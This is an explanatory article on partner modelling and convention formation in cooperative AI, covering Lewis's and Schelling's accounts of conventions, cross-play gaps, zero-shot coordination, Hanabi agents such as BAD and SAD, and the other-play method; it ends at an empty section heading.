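# Partner modeling and convention formation in cooperative AI

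## Coordination, conventions and theory of mind

Cooperative AI research studies agents that work with people or other programs. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a card-playing program or a household robot. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has seen so far. In the simplest case, researchers give every agent on a team the same score and let them learn to raise it over many practice games.

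A team can reach a high score by forming a convention or by using theory of mind. A convention is a regularity that gives an action an agreed meaning, where another regularity would have served as well. Team members use theory of mind when they infer what a partner knows, believes or intends, and use that inference to predict or interpret what the partner does. In both cases the agent has a partner model, which is whatever it uses, explicit or learned, to predict or interpret its partner's actions. While the partner stays the same, an observer can't tell from the score alone whether the team used a convention or theory of mind.

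### Conventions and focal points

Discussions of conventions usually start with the philosopher David Lewis. His *Convention* (1969) begins with coordination problems, in which people's interests mostly coincide, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and at least two combinations of choices would work. One of his examples comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes without warning. To restore the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to follow a rule that the original caller rings back, though the rule could have picked the person called, or the older of the two. Lewis thought the actual rule was slightly more convenient, since the original caller might still remember the number, but it lasted because each resident expected the other to follow it.

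Under his first definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention in a group if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do. A fuller version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, adds that there must be an incompatible alternative that people would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had been following it. It also requires that all these conditions be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Conventions are arbitrary because such an alternative exists, so eating and sleeping are not conventions even though everybody does them.

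Expectations can come from an agreement, from precedent, or from working through the other person's reasoning. If I know what you believe and want, I can figure out what you will probably do. But what you do depends on what you expect of me, so I may have to replicate your attempt to replicate my reasoning. Lewis thought people usually go no further than about the fourth level of this replication.

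For Lewis, then, an ordinary convention involves a good deal of theory of mind. He held that a child who conforms without any reason is not party to the convention. By that standard, a trained agent might have no conventions, only habits that happen to fit its partner's. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that Lewis's account is too intellectual. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they still speak it by convention, because the language is arbitrary even though they don't realize it. Researchers who study trained agents mostly use "convention" in something like Burge's sense, and leave open what, if anything, the agents expect of each other.

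*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) considers a couple who lose each other in a store, with no precedent to follow and no way to talk. Each looks for a place so obvious that the other will also see it as obvious, perhaps the lost-and-found. Economists and philosophers call such a place a focal point. It has to stand out, and it helps a lot if it is unique; if the store has several lost-and-found desks, the couple won't know which to choose. Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he called an unscientific sample. When asked to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the 4 who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

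Which option is a focal point depends on who is choosing. When Schelling asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York, most chose Grand Central Station, and he suspected this had to do with the fact that they lived in New Haven, Connecticut. Two programs built by different companies may have no such shared background.

### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

The standard mathematical model of a team like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state. Each agent gets its own observation, which may reveal only part of that state, and chooses an action. The actions together set the odds of the next state, and they produce one reward that all the agents share. Write π for the policies of the whole team. The team's expected return is then

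J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is everyone's actions at that step, R is the shared reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the average over all the chance involved, including randomness in the agents' own choices.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it was trained with, and the self-play return is just J(π). Cross-play puts together agents from separate training runs. For two two-player teams π and ρ, the cross-play return is

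XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ]

so one member of each team plays with one member of the other, in both seatings. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers train several teams from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in training) and enter the score of every pairing in a square table. The diagonal gives the average self-play score and the remaining cells give the average cross-play score. The difference is the self-play to cross-play gap. A large gap means that the agents lean on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

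*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) contains a game small enough to work through by hand. Two agents act once, simultaneously, and both receive the reward shown in the table. The action labels come from an example about robots trying not to collide in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021).

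| | Partner swerves right | Partner swerves left | Partner slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve right | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Swerve left | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Robots trained together can score 2 by both swerving right or both swerving left. Swapping the names "right" and "left" throughout the table leaves it unchanged, and a relabelling that leaves a game unchanged is called a symmetry. Because of this symmetry, separate training runs will settle on right or left more or less at random. When a robot from a "right" team is paired with one from a "left" team, the score is −2, whichever seat each one takes. In a large population split evenly between the two, a random pair matches half the time, so the average score is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0.

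Slowing down earns 1 with any partner. The alternative earns 2 in self-play but 0 with strangers, so training that rewards only the self-play score will favor the alternative, even though slowing down is the better policy with strangers.

Whether a robot should swerve depends on how sure it is of what its partner will do. If the partner goes right with probability p and left otherwise, going right earns an average of 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. This exceeds the guaranteed 1 from slowing down only when p is above three quarters. In a single round, the game itself gives the robot no basis for that much confidence. Over many rounds with the same partner, the robot can easily gain it by slowing down for a round or two, watching which way the partner goes, and then doing the same.

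think of in which modelling a partner pays.

Cross-play usually pairs agents trained with the same code but different random seeds, which may overstate how well they coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Wolski's team tested this in the card game Yōkai with Other-Play, a method for training agents to cooperate with partners they haven't trained with. They built 22 variants of the code, differing in details such as the type of neural network and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that scored adequately in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This negligible difference supports the usual practice of pairing seeds, though the test covered only one game and one method.

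### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) consider several firms building self-driving cars that will meet in traffic. They ask which learning rule the firms should all adopt, given that the firms cannot coordinate on the strategies their cars end up with. Zero-shot coordination is coordination between such agents at their first meeting, when neither has a record of the other's behavior or time to adjust its policy. Hu and colleagues also assume that the designers share no names for actions or observations, so the agents cannot use a focal point like "heads".

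Treutlein and colleagues found a problem with that last assumption. When they made it precise, the best algorithm needed an arbitrary rule for breaking ties between equally good strategies, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid such arbitrary choices. They suggested instead allowing designers to share the general idea of a training method, but no code, parameters or random seeds.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older and wider problem of working with unfamiliar partners of any origin, including people and agents built by other methods. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a casual soccer match among strangers. A player who joins has had no chance to arrange roles beforehand and cannot reprogram the others. Teammates share an objective but may also have aims of their own, as when a forward earns a bonus for goals.

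A natural approach to ad hoc teamwork is to learn a best response, the policy that scores highest with a given partner or set of partners. In the three-action game, this can lead to a different choice than zero-shot coordination does. Suppose nine in ten robots swerve right and the rest swerve left. The best response is to swerve right, which averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. A designer who doesn't know these proportions, and knows only that the other designers are in the same position, does better to have the robot slow down. Treutlein and colleagues add that the quality of a best response depends on the partners it is learned for, and partners trained by self-play may be hard for any other agent to work with.

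Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" differently, so two papers can both report success at it after testing quite different things. Mirsky and colleagues count it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have the same reward, while Hu and colleagues stress that the partners have also been prepared for meeting strangers. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) uses the term for partners trained by other methods and for human players.

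When the partner is a person, researchers often start from recordings. Behavioural cloning uses them to train a policy to predict what a player did from what the player saw. The resulting policy can serve as a human proxy, which replaces a human partner in tests or acts as a training partner to which another agent learns a best response. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, attribute the growing use of such clones to the cost of testing with people. Because a clone copies what people did with the partners in the recordings, it may be a poor guide to what they would do with a new partner that behaves oddly.

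### Telling inference from habit

A high team score can therefore come from a learned code or from real inference about a partner. Changing the partner is the obvious way to separate them, and most of the evidence on trained agents comes from tests of this kind. These tests are weaker evidence about theory of mind than they seem. The robot that always slows down loses nothing when its partner changes, even though it doesn't need to consider its partner. Meanwhile, two excellent reasoners who must choose between right and left, with no information about what the other will do, will crash half the time. A drop in score is good evidence that the players used a convention, although, as Fukushima and Puphal point out, it doesn't reveal what the convention was or where in the game they used it. Whether the score recovers as the agent sees more of its new partner is better evidence about theory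 of mind.

A partner's mistakes give another kind of evidence about whether an agent reasons about its partner or only follows a convention. Suppose an Oberlin caller forgets the rule that the original caller rings back after a call is cut off, and waits by the phone. The other person will wait too if they only follow the rule, but if they think about the caller, they will conclude after a minute that the caller has forgotten, and ring. Similarly, when a signal makes no sense given what the partner could see, an agent that only follows a code takes it at its agreed meaning, while one that reasons about the partner has grounds to discount it. Training with partners who make mistakes could produce the same tolerance without this reasoning, so the test should use kinds of mistakes the agent hasn't met.

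New tasks can reveal what an agent learned. In an example from Lewis, I telephoned you yesterday, the line went dead, and I rang back. Today you telephone me and the line goes dead again. The precedent could be that I ring back or that the original caller does, since yesterday's call fits both. A code tied to the details of one game may transfer poorly or not at all to another, whereas an estimate of a partner's abilities or goals could still be useful there.

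The remaining option is to examine what the agent represents. Some designers build a partner model into the agent. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network that takes a partner's behavior as input and outputs the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. The training labels come from the game, so one can check the network's predictions directly, but in this case it is an open question whether they improve play.

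*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that agents with a general-purpose memory formed internal representations of their partners' competence, even though they learned from task reward alone and were not instructed to model anyone. These representations extended to partners the agents had not met, but they formed only when the agents could influence how the work was divided. Representing competence is a more modest achievement than representing a belief or an intention, and a network can contain information that does not affect what the agent does. To show that an agent uses its partner model, an experimenter would have to alter the representation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

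## Hanabi agents trained by self-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test of whether AI agents can reason about what others believe and intend. Hanabi has since become the most common setting for research on conventions in trained agents.

### The game and the challenge

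In Hanabi, two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card in the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Each player holds five cards, or four in games with four or five players, and can see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A played card goes on its stack if it is next in sequence. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. To give a hint, a player names a color or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. A team that loses its third life scores zero, however many cards it has played.

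Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the color and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose the red stack is empty and Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red. Bob doesn't know its rank. But hints are scarce, and Alice would have little reason to mention the card unless he could play it, so he plays it. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners reason like this in their first game.

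Experienced players use a more elaborate move, the finesse. Suppose Alice tells Carol that one of Carol's cards is a 2. The team needs the white 2, so Carol will assume that she has it, but her card is the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1. Bob, who plays before Carol, sees that the hint will mislead her. The only sensible explanation is that Bob has the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, which makes Carol's red 2 playable, so Alice gets two cards played with one hint token.

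Bard and colleagues took moves like these as evidence that theory of mind is central to how people learn Hanabi, though they acknowledged that this is hard to quantify. They challenged researchers to build agents that score highly in self-play and, separately, agents that play well with unfamiliar teammates after observing ten of their games.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Bob's inference about the red card depends on what Alice believes, which depends on how she expects Bob to interpret her hint, and so on. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018) introduced a method, BAD, that avoids this regress. BAD keeps a public belief, which assigns probabilities to the hidden cards using only what all the players know: the cards on the table, the discards, the hints and everyone's past actions. Every player can therefore compute the same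 belief separately.

The public belief leaves out what each player privately sees, and a good player has to use that too. BAD handles this with an imaginary public agent that has access only to public information. Since it can't see the hands, it chooses a mapping that gives the player whose turn it is an action for each hand she might see, rather than a single action. The player looks at her partner's cards and takes the action the mapping gives for them. Everyone knows the mapping, so when they see her action they can rule out every hand for which the mapping specifies a different action.

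Here is a small example. Everyone knows from earlier hints that Bob's first card is either the blue 3, which the team could play now, or a blue 4, which it could not. One blue 3 and two blue 4s are unaccounted for, so the public belief gives the 3 a probability of 1/3 and the 4 a probability of 2/3. The public agent chooses this mapping for Alice: if you see the 3, hint blue; if you see the 4, discard. Alice hints blue. By Bayes' rule,

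P(3 | blue hint) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3) = 1

so Bob can safely play the card. Taken literally, the hint told him nothing, because he already knew the card was blue. If Alice had discarded instead, he would have known that it was a 4. And if the mapping had told her to hint blue in both cases, the probability would have stayed at 1/3.

During training, the public agent tries out different mappings, and a neural network learns which ones lead to high scores. The players share a random seed, so they all know which mapping is in use, even when it is experimental. Calculating exact probabilities for the hands is impractical in full Hanabi, because two players can start with about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands. Foerster and colleagues therefore stored a separate set of probabilities for each card and estimated the updates from a sample of 3,000 hands.

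BAD averaged 24.174 points in two-player self-play under the scoring it trained with, which let a team keep its points after losing all its lives. Under the published rules it averaged 23.917, still ahead of the best hand-written programs, which scored about 23. Foerster and colleagues estimate that around 40% of the information the players had about their cards came from conventions, and the rest from literal hints and card counting.

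They describe the update as closely related to theory of mind, and the two are alike in that Bob infers what Alice saw from what she did. But he doesn't have to infer how she chooses her actions, because the method gives him her mapping from observations to actions.

### The Simplified Action Decoder

BAD needs a lot of computation and some built-in knowledge of the game. In *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Foerster (2019) dropped BAD's explicit belief. Their SAD agents use a neural network with a memory that learns what to retain from past observations and actions.

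Without BAD's shared mappings, exploration makes hints less informative. Agents learn by trial and error, so they have to make some random moves in training, and a random move gives a partner no information about the cards. Suppose Alice has ten legal actions and picks one at random a fifth of the time. She hints blue with probability 0.82 when she sees the 3 and 0.02 when she sees the 4. After a blue hint, Bob's confidence that he has the 3 is about 0.95 instead of 1. If all her moves were random, it would stay at 1/3.

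Hu and Foerster's solution was to have each agent choose two actions per turn during training. The game carries out one of them, which may be random. The other, called the greedy action, is the one the agent currently rates highest, and the partner sees it as an extra input. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are the same and the partner no longer needs the extra input. Some versions of the agent also had to predict hidden properties of the cards as an auxiliary task.

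The table gives average self-play scores under the published rules, using the best training run for each learned agent. SmartBot is a hand-written program. ACHA, the stronger of two standard learning agents that Bard and colleagues tested, trained on 20 billion turns.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
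| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| SAD | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.08 | 23.81 | 23.47 | 22.25 |

SAD scored only slightly higher than BAD, but it ran on a single machine with two GPUs. Showing the greedy action made little difference with two players, where the same network reached 23.96 without it. It mattered more with five players, raising the best score from 21.80 to 23.01.

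### How an arbitrary code arises

A simple model shows how agents can settle on a code that nobody designed. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), a sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in and sends one of two messages. A receiver sees only the message and picks one of two actions. Both get a reward if the action suits the state. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each message, and the receiver has an urn for each message, which starts with one ball for each action. Each agent chooses by drawing a ball at random from the urn for the state or message it saw. After a success, it adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

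At first the messages mean nothing, and the pair succeeds half the time by chance. After one success, the sender will repeat that message in that state with probability 2/3, and the receiver will repeat its response to that message with the same probability. Each further success makes the next one more likely. Depending on chance early on, the pair can end up with message 0 standing for state 0 and message 1 for state 1, or with the reverse, and both codes work perfectly.

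Hanabi agents use neural networks instead of urns, but the same kind of feedback can occur. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a code in which a blue hint means "play your first card". Early in training, an agent might happen to hint blue a few times when its partner's first card is playable, and the partner might play it. The team scores, and training makes both moves more likely. Once the partner tends to play its first card after a blue hint, hinting blue tends to score a point when that card is playable and lose a life when it isn't. The hinting agent learns to hint blue more selectively, when the first card is playable, which makes the hint more reliable, so the partner acts on it more often.

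Agents trained with the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) learned to use red and yellow hints as a signal to play the newest card. After one agent gave such a hint, the other played its newest card on its next move over 80% of the time. This convention is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card, but the choice of red and yellow is arbitrary.

Self-play training can't prefer a more natural code, because its objective is the expected return J(π), which depends only on the score. Hu and colleagues give the formal reason for codes that differ only in their labels. If φ is a relabelling of the colors and both players' policies undergo it, then

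J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂)

Five colors can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a code that gives each color a different role has 120 versions with the same expected score.

Even when two strategies aren't relabellings of each other, the self-play objective ranks them equally if both average, say, 24 points, though people could easily follow one and the other is bizarre. David Wu, who wrote the Hanabi program FireFlower, examined BAD's games for Foerster and colleagues. He noted that a bot's conventions could in principle change completely each turn and repeat every three turns. BAD's conventions didn't do this, and he found most of its hints sensible. A few were strange, and in one game a discard implied that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red.

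The learning algorithm may still favor some codes over others, even though the objective doesn't. Bard and colleagues found that agents trained with Rainbow, another standard method, reached nearly the same strategy in every run, mostly using rank hints to signal that the newest card was playable. They suggest this happened because the agents remembered only the last action and started learning from similar estimates. However, the Rainbow agents scored only 20.64 with two players.

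### When separately trained agents meet

Bard and colleagues paired ten ACHA agents from separate runs with each other and with a Rainbow agent. All of them scored at least 20 in two-player self-play. Their scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost nothing with anyone else. One ACHA agent used color hints to signal that its partner could discard its fourth card, while another used different colors to indicate which card to play. The scoring made the results look worse, because a team that misunderstands three hints gets zero even if it has already played 15 cards.

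Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with each other. In one pairing, an agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Adding an auxiliary task to the training raised the cross-play average to 17.65, perhaps because it encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Training with relabelled colors, the subject of the next section, also helped.

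The size of the drop varies a lot between experiments. Yu and colleagues trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their seeds, and these averaged 14.12 in cross-play. One of Hu and Foerster's released agents scored 20.99 with others that differed only in seed, but Hu and colleagues had picked it for its good cross-play score. Differences in network design don't fully explain the figure of 2.52, since even SAD agents with the same design failed to coordinate in that experiment. Newer agents still have the problem. In 2025, Forkel and colleagues reported 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play for a standard method that did little to keep the agents' choices random.

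These papers don't report cross-play scores for BAD, but *The Convention Gap* (2026) lists it alongside SAD as a method whose conventions often fail with independently trained partners. The two-card example shows why exact inference doesn't prevent this. Suppose Alice comes from a different training run, in which a blue hint means "save this card", so she hints blue when she sees the 4 and discards when she sees the 3. Bob applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the mapping he knows is wrong for this Alice, so he concludes that he certainly has the 3. He actually has the 4, and he loses a life by playing it.

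Bob would do better if he allowed for this possibility. Let q be the probability that Alice uses his code, and suppose that otherwise she uses the reverse. The blue hint then gives

P(3 | blue hint) = q / (q + 2(1 − q)) = q / (2 − q)

If q is 0.9, Bob should be 82% confident that he has the 3. If q is 0.5, his confidence should stay at 1/3 and he should ignore the hint. BAD in effect sets q to 1, which is right in self-play, where the partner uses the same code. SAD doesn't calculate the belief explicitly, but its network learns what hints mean from a single partner, so it has the same weakness.

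When a partner takes an action that the assumed policy rules out, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the update is undefined. SmartBot, which assumes that its partners follow its own rules, can conclude that no possible card fits what it has seen. When Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA agents, it crashed every time, and after simple fixes the pair scored zero points.

To test how much the resemblance between partners matters, Yu and colleagues paired 30 agents from three training methods in all 900 combinations. For each pairing, they calculated how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner in the same situation. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this measure, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91, so an agent did well with a new partner mainly to the extent that it played like the old one. One response is to learn what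 actions mean from several partners. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) trained models to infer hidden cards from the games of six or twelve different policies and tested them on a policy left out of training.

### Codes for a fixed team

A private code is a problem only if the team might change. If the same programs will always play together, outsiders don't need to understand their signals, and an artificial code can be extremely efficient.

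HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, uses a single hint to give each of the other four players a recommendation. Each player has four cards and can be told to play or discard any one of them, which makes eight basic recommendations, numbered from 0 to 7. The hinting player works out the best recommendation for each partner and adds up the numbers. If they are 2, 5, 3 and 7, the total is 17, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so the player gives the type of hint that stands for 1. The first partner can see the other three hands and works out that their recommendations are 5, 3 and 7, which add up to 15. The first partner's own recommendation must then be 2, the only number from 0 to 7 that brings the total to one with a remainder of 1. The other three partners work out their recommendations the same way.

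WTFWThat, a program that uses a related code, averages 24.89 with five players, compared with SAD's 23.01, and gets a perfect score in 91.5% of games. These programs follow fixed rules designed for games in which every player follows them, so a near-perfect self-play score is poor evidence of theory of mind in Bard and colleagues' sense.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) attributes the problem to the tests researchers use. In its experiments, agents that trained together sometimes learned to ignore their observations entirely and rely on conventions, but the same methods produced agents that used their observations when the task required it. On this view, conventions are a sign that a benchmark may not test the reasoning it was meant to test. This criticism is less convincing for Hanabi, where hints are so scarce that any strong team has to use them to convey more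 than their literal content.

Competitive Hanabi players also use elaborate conventions. Fukushima and Puphal point out that a community of players publishes its system and teaches it to newcomers. Two strangers who have learned it can therefore play together without practicing as a team first, which two SAD agents from separate training runs usually can't do.

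## Other-play and training with relabelled partners

Competitive Hanabi players have agreed on conventions, but designers who haven't done so need a training method that doesn't require agreement. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, in which an agent practices with a partner whose labels for actions and observations change at random from game to game. They introduced it with a puzzle about levers.

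### The lever game

Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they receive the amount written on it, and otherwise they get nothing. When all ten levers pay 1, the strangers can only guess, and they match one time in ten.

Suppose that one of the levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Two strangers who pick at random among the other nine will match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever gives the lowest reward, but it is the only one that both strangers can single out, and if they both choose it they get 0.9 every time.

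The 0.9 lever can be the better choice even when the partner probably won't pull it. If the partner pulls it with probability p and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, the 0.9 lever has an expected reward of 0.9p and each other lever has an expected reward of (1 − p)/9. The 0.9 lever is therefore better whenever p is above about 0.11.

Self-play training doesn't find this answer, because a team that trains together can settle on one of the nine levers and score 1. Across 30 random seeds, Hu and colleagues found that self-play agents did this and then failed with partners from other runs, while other-play agents scored 0.9 with partners from their own and other runs. Learning a best response to a population of self-play agents doesn't help either. Treutlein and colleagues point out that those agents are spread over the nine levers, so the best response is also to pick one of the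 nine.

### A randomly relabelled partner

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. A relabelling φ maps the states, actions and observations of a Dec-POMDP one-to-one onto themselves. It is a symmetry if, for all states, actions and observations,

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

where P gives the odds of the next state s′, R the reward and O the odds of each observation. In the lever game, every rearrangement of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, which makes 362,880 of them. Exchanging the 0.9 lever with another one is not, because it changes the rewards.

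A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π responds to a blue hint by playing the first card, and φ swaps blue and red, then φ(π) responds to a red hint by playing the first card. Writing Φ for the set of all symmetries, the other-play objective is

J_OP(π) = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

so it is the expected return when one player's partner is relabelled at random. For a team that always pulls the third of the nine equal levers, the self-play return is 1 but the other-play return is 1/9, since the relabelled partner is equally likely to end up at any of the nine. The team that always pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 on both. As Forkel and colleagues show, the other-play objective likewise favors slowing down in the game with the three driving actions.

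Hu and colleagues proved that this objective equals the return of two players who each pick a relabelling at random, independently of each other, and keep it for the whole game. The proof has two steps. First, relabelling both players in the same way leaves the score unchanged, so for any symmetry φ₁,

J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) = J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂)))

and this also holds on average over all choices of φ₁. Second, following a random relabelling with a fixed one gives another random relabelling, just as cutting a well-shuffled deck leaves it well shuffled. The average therefore doesn't change if φ₂ replaces the combination of φ₁ and φ₂ on the right-hand side:

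J_OP(π) = E[ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ] = J(π_Φ)

Here π_Φ is the uniform mixture of all relabelled versions of π. Pairing π with π_Φ matches the case where two designers have trained the same policy but share no labels, so an agent can estimate its score with the other designer's agent while practicing only with itself.

Hu and colleagues also argued that other-play is the best rule for designers to agree on. Without labels, no learning rule can distinguish a policy from its relabelled versions, so it must produce all of them with equal probability. Under any rule, the paired agents will therefore play a uniform mixture of relabelled policies, and other-play finds the mixture with the highest return. If one designer uses it, the other can't do better with a different rule.

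This argument assumes that the designers share a goal, all adopt the rule, know the symmetries and have no labels in common. It also assumes that only one mixture is best, which Treutlein and colleagues showed is sometimes false. The Yōkai test by Wolski and colleagues suggests that coding details matter little, but none of its variations changed the symmetries, so it can't show what happens when designers have different lists of symmetries.

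### Results in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random rearrangement of the five colors, out of 120 possible, at the start of each training game. The agent sees and acts on the game through that rearrangement. Suppose red cards look blue to Alice and green to Bob. When Alice gives what she sees as a blue hint, Bob sees a green hint about the same cards. A code in which blue means "play your first card" is useless, because Bob can't tell which color Alice saw. He can still learn that the cards are the same color as a particular stack on the table, since that is true under any rearrangement.

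They added other-play to SAD and to SAD with the auxiliary task, and trained 12 agents with each method, as they had for plain SAD. The last column leaves out the agent that did worst in cross-play.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
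| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised cross-play scores and barely lowered self-play scores. The auxiliary task alone did slightly better than other-play alone, though, so a good part of the combined cross-play score of 22.07 comes from a technique that doesn't use symmetry. Agents with the simplest network coordinated almost perfectly, and scores fell as the networks became more complex.

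Of the SAD agents trained with other-play, the one that did best in cross-play used color hints mainly to tell its partner to save a card, or to narrow down a card together with a later rank hint. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to follow. That agent's worst partner used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colors can't disrupt this code, because every color has the same meaning.

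Treutlein and colleagues suspected that the remaining gap of more than 8 points for SAD with other-play reflects a flaw in the method, and not just imperfect training. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence of some imperfect training. It took the same 12 agents and, at each turn, ran the network on several relabelled versions of what the agent had seen, translated the answers back and averaged them. This would not change a perfectly symmetric policy, but with ten relabellings the cross-play average rose from 15.32 to 16.48, and the share of games in which the team lost all its lives fell from 30.8% to 24.6%. Other-play had therefore not made the agents fully symmetric. Since the averaging recovered only about a point, most of the gap probably has another cause, such as codes that don't depend on which color is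 which.

Hu and colleagues also tested their method with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, and told them nothing about the bots. Each person played one game with the best agent trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task, and one with a self-play agent that Hu and Foerster had released. For each deck, one person played with the other-play agent and a different person played with the self-play agent.

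People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, keeping their points even if they lost all their lives. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and scored lower on 3. The difference is large for such a small sample, but the test compared two finished bots, so it can't show how much of it came from relabelling. The other-play bot also did much worse with people than with other bots of its kind.

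### Incompatible optima

Treutlein and colleagues used a game with two levers and two rounds to show that other-play can have several best answers. In each round, the players get 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other did. The players have no way to tell the levers apart at first, so they have to start at random. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan guarantees a match in the second round. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

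Both plans have an other-play return of ½, the highest possible. The first round averages 0, and the second scores 1 in the half of games where the players matched in the first round and averages 0 in the rest. But when a player who repeats is paired with one who switches, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and their average return falls to −½. In practice, other-play training produced both plans.

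A third lever would remove the problem. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-lever version in which other-play has a single best plan. If the players match in the first round, they repeat their choice, since switching would leave them two levers to choose between. Otherwise, both move to the lever neither has used. With 1 point for each match and nothing for a miss, this plan earns 4/3 points on average.

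Treutlein and colleagues propose a way to break ties. The designers share a neural network with fixed random weights that assigns a number to each possible record of a game. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, up to 32 in the experiments, and keeps the one whose games have the highest average number. This brought cross-play scores close to the best possible, and they proved that the method is optimal when designers share no labels. However, sharing a random network is itself an arbitrary agreement. A common preference for simple plans would be easier to justify and might be enough to choose repeating over switching.

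In another of their games, no tie-breaking rule gives a sensible result. One player has an extra task in the last round, which distinguishes the two players. The best other-play policies use this difference to decide who changes levers after a miss, but the choice of player is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues think both players should choose at random again. That plan scores lower on the other-play objective, so it is never among the tied policies that a tie-breaking rule chooses between.

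### Finding the symmetries

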